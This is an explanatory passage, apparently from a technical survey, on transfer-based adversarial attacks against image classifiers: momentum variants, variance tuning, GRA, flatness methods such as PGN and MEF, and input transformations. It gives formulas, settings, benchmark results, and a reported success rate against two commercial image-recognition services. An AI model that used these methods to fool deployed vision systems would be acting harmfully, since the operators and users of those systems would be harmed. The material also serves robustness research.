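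That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because successive running sums share most of their terms. If ten gradients had equal length and were at right angles to one another, the running sums after nine and ten steps would still have a similarity of 0.95. Real gradients are close to this case, since Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* that the similarity between raw gradients of different iterations is close to zero. So momentum would make the updates steadier even if the steadier direction were no better.

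The other explanation is that steady updates cancel each other less and so produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm, which may itself help transfer. In the two-value example, the L2 norm is 16 for I-FGSM and 22.6 for MI-FGSM. Momentum also makes real perturbations more conspicuous. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, measured this with the Fréchet Inception distance, which rises as the statistics of two sets of images diverge. With a budget of 8, the distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM and 30.3 for MI-FGSM.

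The direction of the perturbation must matter as well as its size, because FGSM produces about the largest L2 norm that the budget allows, yet transfers far less well than MI-FGSM. Plausibly, each gradient combines a component that other models share with one specific to the surrogate at that point, and adding gradients from several points cancels more of the surrogate-specific component. The experiments with MI-FGSM alone do not prove this, but it fits the later variants, most of which improve by taking gradients from more points or better-chosen ones.

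Momentum also helps in the L2 version of the attack, where Dong and colleagues moved the image along the running sum rather than its sign. In a test with six surrogates at once, momentum raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 65.3% to 89.7%.

### Looking ahead and looking around

Several variants keep the running sum but change where the attacker measures the gradient. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared four of them on the same images. The table gives the results with Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16 and ten steps.

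| Attack | Where it measures the gradient | Gradients per image | Success on Inception v4 (%) | Success on ResNet-101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | At the current image | 10 | 44.5 | 36.3 |
| NI-FGSM | Ahead, along the running sum | 10 | 51.9 | 41.0 |
| PI-FGSM | Ahead, along the last gradient | 10 | 60.2 | 49.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | At 11 points along the last average gradient | 110 | 72.7 | 59.5 |

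Success rates for these attacks can be compared safely only within one study. Four papers report rates between 44.4% and 54.3% for plain MI-FGSM on the same transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, with the same perturbation budget and number of steps.

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the look-ahead. Since the attack is about to move along the running sum anyway, NI-FGSM first jumps some way in that direction, measures the gradient there, and then returns to take its step from the original position. The look-ahead point is

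$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t^* + \alpha \mu\, g_t$$

The attack updates the running sum with the gradient at this point instead of the gradient at the current image. It is otherwise the same as MI-FGSM.

NI-FGSM jumps ahead along the accumulated momentum before computing the gradient, so it responds to a change in slope one step earlier than MI-FGSM. The jump adds almost no computation, since each step still needs only one gradient. Lin and colleagues ran both attacks with 4 to 16 steps, and NI-FGSM transferred better at every length.

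The formula divides the gradient by its L1 norm, which leaves entries that average 1/268,203 in magnitude for an Inception v3 image. Even after nine steps, the jump would be less than a ten-thousandth of a colour step per value, too small to matter. The measured gains suggest that the attack's code instead divides by the mean absolute value of the gradient's entries, which makes the first jump average 1.6 colour steps. The choice has no effect in MI-FGSM, because taking the sign discards the overall scale.

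The gain from the look-ahead depends on the surrogate. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, it was 7.4 points in the table above, and Wang, Chen and colleagues found a similar gain of 7.7. Zhang and colleagues found an average gain of 1.8 points with VGG-16 as the surrogate. Tao, Long and colleagues found a gain of 1.3 points from ResNet-34 to Inception v3, with a budget of 8.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspected that the running sum is a poor guide to where to look, because it contains too much old information. Their PI-FGSM looks ahead along the most recent gradient only, and this simple change gained another 8.3 points on Inception v4. EMI-FGSM, the "enhanced momentum" attack, goes further and averages the gradients at N points on a line through the current image:

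$$\bar{g}_{t+1} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t^* + c_i \cdot \bar{g}_t,\, y), \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\bar{g}_{t+1}}{\|\bar{g}_{t+1}\|_1}$$

The line runs in the direction of the previous average, and the coefficients c are evenly spaced between −7 and 7. Half of the points lie behind the current image, so EMI-FGSM smooths the gradient along the line more than it looks ahead. With a single point, it becomes MI-FGSM. Success rises quickly as the number of points increases to 11 and only slightly after that, while the computation grows in proportion to the number of points.

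EMI-FGSM needs eleven times as many gradients as the other three attacks, so the comparison in the table is uneven, though the extra computation would probably not help MI-FGSM much because it gains little from additional steps. The choice of line also matters. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried sampling along the running sum and at random points around the image, and both versions transferred considerably less well to undefended models. Drawing the coefficients at random from a uniform or bell-shaped distribution made little difference, with success on Inception v4 staying between 73.0% and 74.7%. Variance tuning also samples points around the image, but uses them to correct the gradient.

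### Building up momentum first

The running sum is empty at the start, so the first step of MI-FGSM is the same as a step of I-FGSM, and the next few steps rely on only a handful of gradients. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that these early directions agree less with the rest of the attack than the later ones do. Their remedy, global momentum initialisation or GI-FGSM, is a warm-up. The attacker runs MI-FGSM for P steps with a step size S times as large as usual:

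$$x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + S \cdot \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}) \right\}$$

The attacker then throws away the altered image, keeps the running sum, and starts the normal ten-step attack from the original image.

Wang, Chen and colleagues chose P = 5 and S = 10. With α = 1.6, each warm-up step is as large as the whole budget. The first therefore produces the FGSM image, and the later ones jump between distant corners of the permitted range, so the sum includes gradients from places that small steps would never reach. The warm-up supplies five of the six gradients used for the first real step and five of the fifteen used for the last. The attack needs 15 gradients per image instead of 10.

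In transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the warm-up raised the success of MI-FGSM from 44.4% to 54.1% and that of NI-FGSM from 52.1% to 58.7%. The largest gain for MI-FGSM was in transfer from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3, where success rose from 58.7% to 73.9%. To test whether the extra steps alone explained the gains, Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the warm-up with a control that also took five large steps and then ten small ones, but without returning to the original image. Both versions also changed the input image randomly at each step. The warm-up version was 7.6 points better on Inception v4 and 7.7 points better on Inception-ResNet v2, but on ResNet-101 the difference was only 0.1 points.

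When Zhang and colleagues retested the warm-up on VGG-16, it raised the average success rate of MI-FGSM from 55.6% to 60.7% but slightly lowered that of NI-FGSM, from 57.4% to 56.9%. They then replaced the warm-up with a simpler step, adding up the gradients at five random points within the budget, which raised the two rates to 64.4% and 64.8%. Sampling the whole permitted region before the attack starts seems to be what helps, and rehearsing the attack is not the best way to do that.

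### Adaptive step sizes

Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for every parameter. It keeps one running average m of the gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves each parameter in proportion to m/√v. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, adapted it for attacks as AI-FGM:

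$$s_{t+1} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{\delta + \sqrt{v_{t+1}}}, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \alpha_t \cdot \frac{s_{t+1}}{\|s_{t+1}\|_2} \right\}$$

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. Taking the sign of s would remove the effect of the adaptive part, because √v is always positive and m/√v therefore has the same sign as m. AI-FGM keeps the sizes of the values in s and clips the result to stay within the budget. Its steps also shrink. With the settings Yin and colleagues chose, the first of ten steps is about three times as long as the last.

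With Inception v3 as the surrogate, AI-FGM raised the success rate against Inception v4 from 54.3% to 60.7%, using one gradient per step. With Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, the gains on undefended victims were less than two points. The experiment does not show which change was responsible, since AI-FGM differs from MI-FGSM in three ways: it scales its steps adaptively, shrinks them over time and omits the sign function. Omitting the sign could account for part of the gain, since Cheng and colleagues raised MI-FGSM's success rate by up to four points on the same pair of models with that change alone.

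### The objection from optimisation theory

Attacks that take sign steps of constant size may never settle at the highest loss within the budget. They can keep jumping back and forth across a peak, as I-FGSM does in the earlier example with steps of 1.6. Tao, Long and colleagues attribute this to the effective step size. The sign of a slope g is g/|g|, so a sign step of size α is an ordinary gradient step with step size α/|g|. With α = 1.6, the effective step size is 3.2 for a slope of 0.5 and 1,600 for a slope of 0.001. Standard convergence proofs need step sizes that shrink, but these grow without limit as the slope flattens near a peak. Momentum makes the effective step sizes less erratic but does not make them shrink.

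Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, connect this to transfer. When they transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the success rate of I-FGSM fell from 37.1% after two steps to 15.5% after twenty, and MI-FGSM also got worse with many steps. This decline does not by itself show a failure to converge. I-FGSM with ten steps still fooled the surrogate on 99.7% of the images, and overfitting to the surrogate would produce the same decline. If overfitting is the cause, an attack that converged better could transfer even worse.

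In AdaMI, published in December 2025, Tao, Long and colleagues replace the sign with an adaptive scale. The attack divides each entry of the running sum by the square root of an average of that entry's past squares:

$$v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + (1-\beta)\, g_{t+1}^2, \qquad x_{t+1}^* = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{ x_t^* + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{t}} \cdot \frac{g_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1} + \delta}} \right\}$$

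With β = 0, the fraction on the right is practically the sign of g, as in MI-FGSM. With a larger β, earlier gradients affect the scale for longer. Because the steps shrink with t and do not depend on T, an attacker can stop at any time. By contrast, a ten-step MI-FGSM attack that stops after five steps has used at most half of its perturbation budget.

Tao, Long and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges if the loss is concave, its gradients are bounded and μ decays over time. The loss at the average of all the images visited then approaches the maximum. If the running sums also stay bounded, the gap is at most proportional to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

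The theorem does not closely match the practical attack. It assumes a concave loss, which has no poor local maxima, but momentum is usually justified as a way to escape them. Tao, Long and colleagues argue that concavity is a reasonable assumption because the budget confines the attack to a very small region. The guarantee also applies to the average of the images from all iterations, while the attack returns the last one, and a bound on the surrogate's loss implies nothing about the loss of other models.

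The measured gains are small. With ResNet-34 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 8, AdaMI raised the attack success rate from 36.8% to 38.4% on Inception v3 and from 47.2% to 51.5% on VGG-16. The same change added 1.5 points to NI-FGSM and 0.5 to EMI-FGSM on Inception v3. In a timing test, AdaMI took 23.8 seconds and MI-FGSM took 20.9. AdaMI's perturbations were also more conspicuous, with a Fréchet Inception distance of 34.6 compared with 30.3, so part of the gain may come from larger changes to the image.

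The February 2026 paper by Tao, Dai and colleagues has a more direct fix, which keeps the effective step size of every colour value from ever rising. The attack multiplies each entry of the running sum by a factor d, which starts at 1:

$$d_{t,i} = \min\left( \frac{1}{|g_{t+1,i}|},\; d_{t-1,i} \right)$$

Suppose an entry of the running sum is 2, then 4, then 1. The factor goes from 0.5 to 0.25 and stays there, so the value moves by α, α and 0.25α. While the entry grows, the attack takes the same steps as MI-FGSM. When the entry shrinks, usually because the slopes have started to differ in sign, the steps shrink too, whereas MI-FGSM would still take full steps.

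Tao, Dai and colleagues prove that this attack, MDCS-MI, converges at the rate 1/√T, again for a concave loss and an average image. The proof requires α itself to shrink with the square root of t, but they kept α constant in their experiments. They also used a grid search to set it at two to four times the usual ε/T. Larger steps alone can improve momentum attacks, as Zhang and colleagues found for several attacks when they lengthened the steps by up to 20%.

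With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, MDCS-MI had a higher success rate than MI-FGSM on VGG-16 (67.2% compared with 59.4%) and on Inception v3 (41.3% compared with 36.3%). On two vision transformers, the gains were only 0.9 and 0.2 points. MEF is a much stronger attack that samples gradients around the image. Adding the method to MEF raised success rates on the convolutional models but lowered the rate on one of the transformers from 65.3% to 58.7%.

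Shrinking the steps on a fixed schedule gives gains of similar size but has no convergence proof. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules with ten steps. In the steepest, each step is 37% as long as the one before, so the first step uses 63% of the budget. This schedule raised the average success of MI-FGSM on VGG-16 from 55.6% to 59.9%, but lowered that of EMI-FGSM from 65.0% to 63.8%. A gentler linear schedule raised both, EMI-FGSM by 1.7 points and MI-FGSM by 0.8.

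## Variance tuning and other ways of averaging gradients

An attacker can raise the success rate of MI-FGSM by more than 20 percentage points by averaging the gradients at many images around the current one, whereas adjusting the step sizes usually adds only a few points. The best-known attack of this kind is VMI-FGSM, which Wang and He (2021) introduced in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*.

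At every step, the attacker makes N random copies of the current image by adding a separate random number between −βε and βε to each colour value. With the usual settings (N = 20, β = 1.5 and ε = 16), a value moves by up to 24 colour steps in either direction. That is more than the perturbation budget, but the budget applies only to the final image, and the copies serve just to measure gradients. The attacker averages the 20 gradients and subtracts the gradient at the current image. Wang and He call the result the gradient variance:

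$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i,\, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y), \qquad r_i \sim \mathcal{U}(-\beta\varepsilon,\, \beta\varepsilon)$$

Calling V a variance is misleading. V is the mean gradient of the neighbourhood minus the gradient at its centre, so its entries can be positive or negative, whereas a variance in statistics is the average squared distance from the mean and is never negative.

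VMI-FGSM adds this difference to the gradient of the next step, just before the momentum update:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^*, y) + V(x_{t-1}^*)\|_1}$$

The first step has no earlier neighbourhood to draw on, so V is zero there and the attack starts exactly like MI-FGSM. An example with two colour values shows what happens later:

| | First value | Second value |
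|---|---|---|
| Mean gradient around the previous image | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gradient at the previous image | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Gradient variance V | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gradient at the current image | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Tuned gradient | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The gradient at the current image points towards lowering the second value, but the tuned gradient points towards raising it. The first value keeps its sign but loses most of its weight in the running sum.

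The sum for the second value's tuned slope can be reordered as 0.30 + (−0.15 + 0.20), which is the previous neighbourhood's mean plus the change in the point's own slope since then. If the slopes change little from one step to the next, VMI-FGSM practically follows the neighbourhood mean, one step late. Wang and He name SVRG, a method for training models faster, as one of their inspirations. It corrects its gradients with a formula of the same shape, but averages over training examples rather than nearby images. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues write the attack with V taken at the current image, so the point's own gradient cancels out and only the mean remains.

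### Why a neighbourhood mean might transfer

Averaging the gradients at points around an image gives the gradient of the average loss at those points. An attack that follows this averaged gradient therefore climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss, without the narrow bumps.

Suppose the loss rises by 0.02 for every colour step along one value, plus a ripple that has a height of 0.1 and repeats every four steps. The ripple's slope swings between −0.157 and 0.157, so the total slope is negative at 46% of all points, even though the loss rises overall. A single gradient therefore moves the value in the right direction only 54% of the time. The mean gradient at 20 random points within 24 colour steps has the right sign about 79% of the time, and the mean at 40 points about 87%. If the ripple is specific to the surrogate and other models share the steady rise, the averaged gradient is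 much more useful for fooling them than a single gradient.

### Results, settings and cost

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, variance tuning raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. Wang and He also added it to NI-FGSM, the version that looks ahead along the running sum, and the resulting attack, VNI-FGSM, reached 76.5%. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, when each of four undefended models is the surrogate and the other three are the targets.

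| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| Inception v4 | 48.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 52.9 | 72.6 | 54.5 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 53.4 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 75.9 |

Variance tuning helps most when the surrogate is Inception v3, from which plain MI-FGSM transfers worst. White-box success barely changes. The look-ahead still adds about five points on average after tuning, so the two changes do not just duplicate each other. Success against ensemble-trained models also rises steeply, though from a much lower level.

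The size of the neighbourhood matters more than the number of samples. Wang and He found a marked improvement over MI-FGSM even with β = 0.2, which changes each pixel value by at most 3.2 colour steps. Success on undefended models peaked at β = 1.5. Sampling gave most of its benefit by N = 20, and further samples raised success only slowly, as expected if they mainly reduce random error in the mean.

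VMI-FGSM computes 21 gradients per step where MI-FGSM computes one, so a ten-step attack takes 210 gradients per image. This makes it a poor choice for anyone short of computing power, although MI-FGSM could not match it by taking more steps.

Sample points that take less compute can work just as well on some victims. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 80.7% on Inception v4 for EMI-FGSM, which averages 11 gradients along a line through the current image, and 74.8% for VMI-FGSM. In the 2026 benchmark, which uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate, EMI-FGSM again does better than VMI-FGSM on Inception v3 (64.3% to 57.3%) but worse on a vision transformer (25.2% to 31.9%).

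### Trusting the neighbourhood more when it disagrees

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*, objected that VMI-FGSM corrects the current gradient with information from a place the image has already left. Their attack, GRA, samples around the current image at every step and blends the image's own gradient G with the neighbourhood mean Ḡ. The weight s is the cosine similarity between the two:

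$$s = \frac{G \cdot \bar{G}}{\|G\|_2\, \|\bar{G}\|_2}, \qquad G_{\text{new}} = s \cdot G + (1 - s) \cdot \bar{G}$$

If the current gradient is (0.35, −0.15) and the neighbourhood mean is (0.1, 0.3), their similarity is −0.08, so GRA relies almost entirely on the mean and uses (0.08, 0.34). If the neighbourhood mean were (0.3, −0.1), the similarity would be above 0.99 and GRA would use the image's own gradient almost unchanged. The reasoning is that a gradient needs no correction if it agrees with its surroundings, but probably reflects a quirk of that single point if it disagrees.

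Zhu and colleagues also noticed that five momentum attacks changed the average colour value by only 10 to 11 steps, although the budget allowed 16. More than 95% of the values were still moving in every iteration, so the shortfall came from values that kept reversing direction rather than from values that had stopped early. GRA multiplies the step size of a colour value by 0.94 each time its direction changes, to let it settle closer to a peak. The reduction is mild, since a value that reverses in every iteration still moves 57% as far in the tenth iteration as in the first.

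GRA succeeded 87.1% of the time when transferring from Inception v3 to Inception v4. GRA and VMI-FGSM each use 20 samples per step, but GRA draws them from a much wider neighbourhood, up to 56 colour steps either way. Zhu and colleagues argue that the blending makes such distant samples usable. With only five samples, GRA reached 78.1%, slightly more than VNI-FGSM achieved with 20. A variant that compares the current gradient with each sample separately reached 86.1%, close to the original 87.1%.

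GRA also transferred to commercial systems. Zhu and colleagues attacked four surrogates together and submitted 150 of the resulting images to two Chinese image-recognition services. GRA fooled Tencent Cloud 68.7% of the time and Baidu AI Cloud 64.8%, compared with 57.3% and 54.0% for VNI-FGSM.

### The flat-maximum hypothesis

Several later attacks rest on the idea that an adversarial example transfers better if it lies on a broad plateau of high loss than on a narrow peak. Ge and colleagues borrowed this idea from research on training, where networks often do better on new data if their weights lie in a wide, flat minimum of the loss.

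Suppose that, along some direction, the victim's loss has the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted by three colour steps. An adversarial example at a sharp peak, where the surrogate's loss is 8 and falls by 2 per colour step, would have a loss of only 2 on the victim. One on a plateau, where the surrogate's loss is 5 and falls by 0.1 per step, would have a loss of 4.7. The plateau is therefore better for fooling the victim, even though the sharp peak is better for fooling the surrogate.

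Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) puts this into practice directly. Before each update, the attacker looks for a small extra change n that lowers the loss as much as possible, and then raises the loss at that worst nearby point:

$$\max_{\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x^* + n,\, y)$$

The loss at the worst point can be high only if no deep dip lies nearby. The inner search takes a lot of compute. Ge and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps, with ten inner steps for each update after the first 100.

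#### Penalising steep slopes: PGN

Ge and colleagues measure flatness by the length of the gradient, which is near zero on level ground. Their attack, PGN ("penalizing gradient norm"), subtracts the gradient's length at a random nearby point x′ from the loss there:

$$\max_{x^*} \; J(x', y) - \lambda \cdot \|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2, \qquad \|x' - x^*\|_\infty \le \zeta$$

To climb this objective, the attacker needs to know how the length of the gradient changes from place to place, which depends on the second derivatives of the loss. For an Inception v3 image, the full matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) has about 72 billion entries. PGN avoids it with a finite difference. The attacker measures the gradient at x′, takes a short step of size α downhill, and measures it again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by α, approximates the term the attacker needs. After substitution,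 everything collapses into a weighted average:

$$\nabla_{\text{PGN}} \approx (1 - \delta) \cdot \nabla J(x', y) + \delta \cdot \nabla J(x' + \alpha v,\, y), \qquad v = -\frac{\nabla J(x', y)}{\|\nabla J(x', y)\|_2}, \quad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

For a single colour value, if the loss gets steeper as it rises, the slope just below x′ is smaller than the slope at x′, which lowers the average. If the loss is levelling off, the slope just below x′ is larger, which raises the average. PGN therefore gives more weight to colour values whose loss is approaching a plateau.

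Ge and colleagues tested a penalised I-FGSM with and without the finite-difference approximation, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Computing the second derivatives directly raised success on Inception v4 from 27.8% to 39.2%, and the approximation raised it to 37.9%. The direct version took 470 seconds for 1,000 images and used nearly five times as much memory as plain I-FGSM, while the approximation took 96 seconds and used no extra memory.

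At each step, PGN combines two gradients at each of 20 random points up to 48 colour steps from the current image, then uses the average in its momentum update. Ten steps therefore take 400 gradients per image. Success was highest when the two gradients were weighted equally (δ = 0.5). Using images made on Inception v3, PGN fooled Inception v4 90.6% of the time, compared with 84.5% for RAP.

#### Searching for the worst neighbourhood: MEF

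Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, divided earlier attacks into those based on the worst nearby point, such as RAP and PGN, and those based on an average over nearby points. They ran two of each for 100 iterations on 100 images and compared the gradients of successive updates. The similarity averaged only 0.10 for RAP and 0.25 for PGN, which they took as a sign that these attacks jump from one weak spot to another. The averaging attacks had similarities of 0.38 and 0.88, which suggested that they settle too early on a mediocre plateau.

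Their own attack, MEF, combines the two. It raises the average loss of a small neighbourhood, choosing the worst such neighbourhood within reach:

$$\max_{\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \min_{\|x^c - x^*\|_\infty \le \gamma} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\|x' - x^c\|_\infty \le \xi} \left[ J(x', y) \right]$$

An exact search for the worst neighbourhood would need many gradients, so MEF reuses old ones:

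1. Draw N random points within a distance γ of the current image.
2. Move each point by ξ in the direction that lowers the loss, judging the direction from the gradient stored for that sample at the previous step.
3. Compute the gradient at each moved point and store it for the next step.
4. Normalise the gradients, average them and add the average to the running sum.
5. Move the image by α along the sign of the running sum.

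MEF computes one gradient per sample, half as many as PGN. Qiu and colleagues report that MEF beats PGN by 4 percentage points on average with half as many gradient computations, and by 8 with the same number.

The table compares these attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16. Success rates are in percent, and the last column averages them over seven undefended victims, four of them transformers. GNP, also in the table, penalises the length of the gradient much as PGN does.

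| Attack | Inception v3 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
| GNP | 45.8 | 16.9 | 42.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3 | 31.9 | 54.6 |
| RAP | 63.0 | 23.8 | 58.4 |
| GRA | 81.9 | 46.3 | 71.7 |
| PGN | 85.5 | 50.1 | 75.7 |
| MEF | 91.4 | 68.4 | 86.7 |

### Does flatness explain the gains?

There is good evidence that adversarial examples tend to transfer better when the surrogate's loss is flatter around them. Qiu and colleagues compared nine attacks on 100 images, measuring how much the surrogate's loss changed per unit of distance at random points around each adversarial example. The rank correlation between this slope and the attack's transfer success rate was −0.90 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and −0.87 with Inception v3. Ge and colleagues tested the penalty on its own and found that, with Inception v3 as the surrogate, it raised average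 success on seven victims by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM.

The same measurements by Qiu and colleagues also contain exceptions, so flatness of this kind cannot be the only thing that matters for transfer. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, RAP and NCS (an early version of MEF) found almost equally flat regions, with slopes of 0.065 and 0.063, but NCS succeeded on 94.0% of transfers and RAP on only 79.6%. VNI-FGSM also beat RAP, at 83.9%, although the regions it found were about five times as steep.

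In the benchmark, averaging appears to matter more than the flatness penalty. According to Qiu and colleagues, GNP and PGN have the same objective, but PGN also averages over 20 points in a wide neighbourhood. On the seven victims, GNP is 8.4 points better than MI-FGSM, and PGN is 41.4 points better. GNP's gain is close to what Ge and colleagues found for the penalty alone. GRA has no explicit flatness term, yet it finishes only four points behind PGN. Still, the two explanations overlap, because averaging produces flat maxima even without an explicit flatness term. An attack that follows the mean gradient increases the average loss over a neighbourhood, and a high average requires a fairly broad region of high loss.

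Papers also disagree about how to define flatness. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) distinguishes flatness of the loss from flatness of its gradient, and warns that a region can look flat by one measure but be sharp by the other. Its attack therefore optimises both. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) criticises RAP and PGN for ignoring curvature, and adds a term based on the second derivatives.

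Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory linking flatness to transfer. Qiu and colleagues offer one, a bound on the difference between the loss of the victim f′ and that of the surrogate f on the same altered image:

$$\left| J_{f'}(x + \eta) - J_f(x + \eta) \right| \le \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{\|\eta\|^n}{n!} \left[ R_n(f) + C_n + R_n(f') \right]$$

R₀ is the average change in a model's loss within a small region, R₁ is the average change in its gradient, and so on for higher derivatives. Cₙ is the average difference between the two models' derivatives of order n. The attacker can influence only the surrogate's terms, and flattening the surrogate's loss reduces R₀(f).

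This is weaker support than it seems, because a lower upper bound does not guarantee a smaller difference. C₀, the average gap between the two models' losses nearby, is almost the quantity that the bound is meant to limit. The theorem also concerns flatness around the original image, while the attacks search for flatness around the altered one.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the terms beyond n = 0 hardly matter because the perturbation is much smaller than 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change to any colour value is indeed only 0.063. But they measure differences between gradients by the L2 norm, and the corresponding norm of a perturbation can reach 32 for an Inception v3 image, so the higher terms could be far larger than the first. Their conclusion that flatness on the surrogate is "both necessary and sufficient" for better transfer goes well beyond the theorem.

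They also criticise the theory behind TPA, an earlier attack, for leaving out the higher-order terms. That theory had concluded that flatness plays only a minor part. When they solved MEF's inner search more strictly, with up to four steps of its own, transfer success fell. They blame an imbalance between the two searches. Even so, a more thorough search for flat regions produced worse attacks, which is at least awkward for the flatness hypothesis.

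### Averaging over altered copies of the image

Random noise is only one way to produce neighbours of an image. An attacker can also resize, shift or darken it, which changes many pixels in a coordinated way while leaving the object recognisable. For m alterations T₁ to Tₘ, the attacker replaces the gradient in the momentum update with

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J(T_i(x^*),\, y)$$

The attack backpropagates through each transformation, so the gradient is taken with respect to the pixel values of the untransformed image. The attack uses the transformed copies only to compute gradients and never sends them to the victim model.

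The diverse input method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size. For example, it might shrink a photograph to 280 by 280 pixels and place it at a random position in an empty frame of 299 by 299. In Wang and He's settings, DIM transforms the image with a probability of one half at each step. It needs only one gradient per step, because the running sum averages the gradients across steps.

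The translation-invariant method (TIM) aims at perturbations that work even if the image moves by a few pixels. The direct way is to shift the image, compute the gradient, shift the gradient back, and average over all the shifts. For shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, that would take 49 gradients per step. TIM assumes instead that such small shifts barely change the gradient. All 49 gradients are then copies of the same one, displaced by different amounts, and averaging them is the same as blurring a single gradient:

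$$\nabla_{\text{TIM}} = W * \nabla_x J(x^*, y)$$

Here W is a 7 by 7 grid of weights that decrease from the centre outwards, and the asterisk between W and the gradient means convolution. In one dimension, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a gradient value of −0.1 between neighbours of 0.4 and 0.3 becomes 0.125. Its sign now matches theirs, so the perturbation becomes smoother and neighbouring pixels tend to change in the same direction.

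*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) shifts the perturbation, rather than the photograph, across the image and combines the gradients from several positions.

Lin and colleagues introduced the scale-invariant method (SIM) together with NI-FGSM. It divides every colour value by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and averages the five gradients:

$$\nabla_{\text{SIM}} = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\!\left(\frac{x^*}{2^i},\, y\right)$$

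A pixel value of 200 becomes 200, 100, 50, 25 and 12.5, so each copy is darker than the last. The method relies on the classifier's loss staying about the same on the darker copies. If it does, using each copy is like running the original image through a slightly different model.

#### Combining the transformations

The composite transformation method (CTM) combines all three. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, Wang and He found that CTM raised the success rate of MI-FGSM on Inception v4 from 43.6% to 85.4%. SIM's five copies account for nearly all the extra computation, so CTM needs about a quarter as many gradients as VMI-FGSM, and its success rate is almost 14 points higher. White-box success fell from 100% to 98.7%.

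Variance tuning raised success rates much less when added to CTM than when added to MI-FGSM alone. With CTM, it raised success on Inception v4 by 3.2 points, to 88.6%, or by 7.1 points, to 91.2%, when NI-FGSM was the base. Zhu and colleagues saw the same overlap in gains when they added CTM to GRA, which raised success from 87.1% to 92.7%. The gains are smaller partly because success rates cannot exceed 100%, but noise and transformations may also suppress some of the same features of the surrogate.

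The results of Ge and colleagues fit that interpretation. On Inception v4, DIM alone reached a success rate of 72.2%, PGN alone 90.6%, and the two together 93.6%. Adding TIM to PGN lowered the success rate to 87.6%.

Unlike the other two methods, TIM helps mainly against ensemble-trained models and some other defences. In the same study, it raised MI-FGSM's success on Inception v4 only from 51.0% to 51.6%. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it lowered success on several transformers, for instance from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin. A fair evaluation of TIM therefore has to include both undefended and defended models.

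#### Stronger transformations

More elaborate transformations now outperform most attacks that change only the gradient calculation. The table gives benchmark results under the same conditions as before, with each transformation added to MI-FGSM.

| Method | What it does to the image | Inception v3 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 37.4 | 14.5 | 34.3 |
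| TIM | Small shifts, approximated by a blur | 38.9 | 15.3 | 31.1 |
| SIM | Darker copies | 52.1 | 24.5 | 48.5 |
| DIM | One random resizing per step | 57.1 | 27.5 | 50.9 |
| Admix | Mixes in a little of another photograph | 67.7 | 32.5 | 61.1 |
| DEM | Several resized copies per step | 91.0 | 48.2 | 76.4 |
| DeCoWA | Bends the image elastically | 94.2 | 59.8 | 81.8 |
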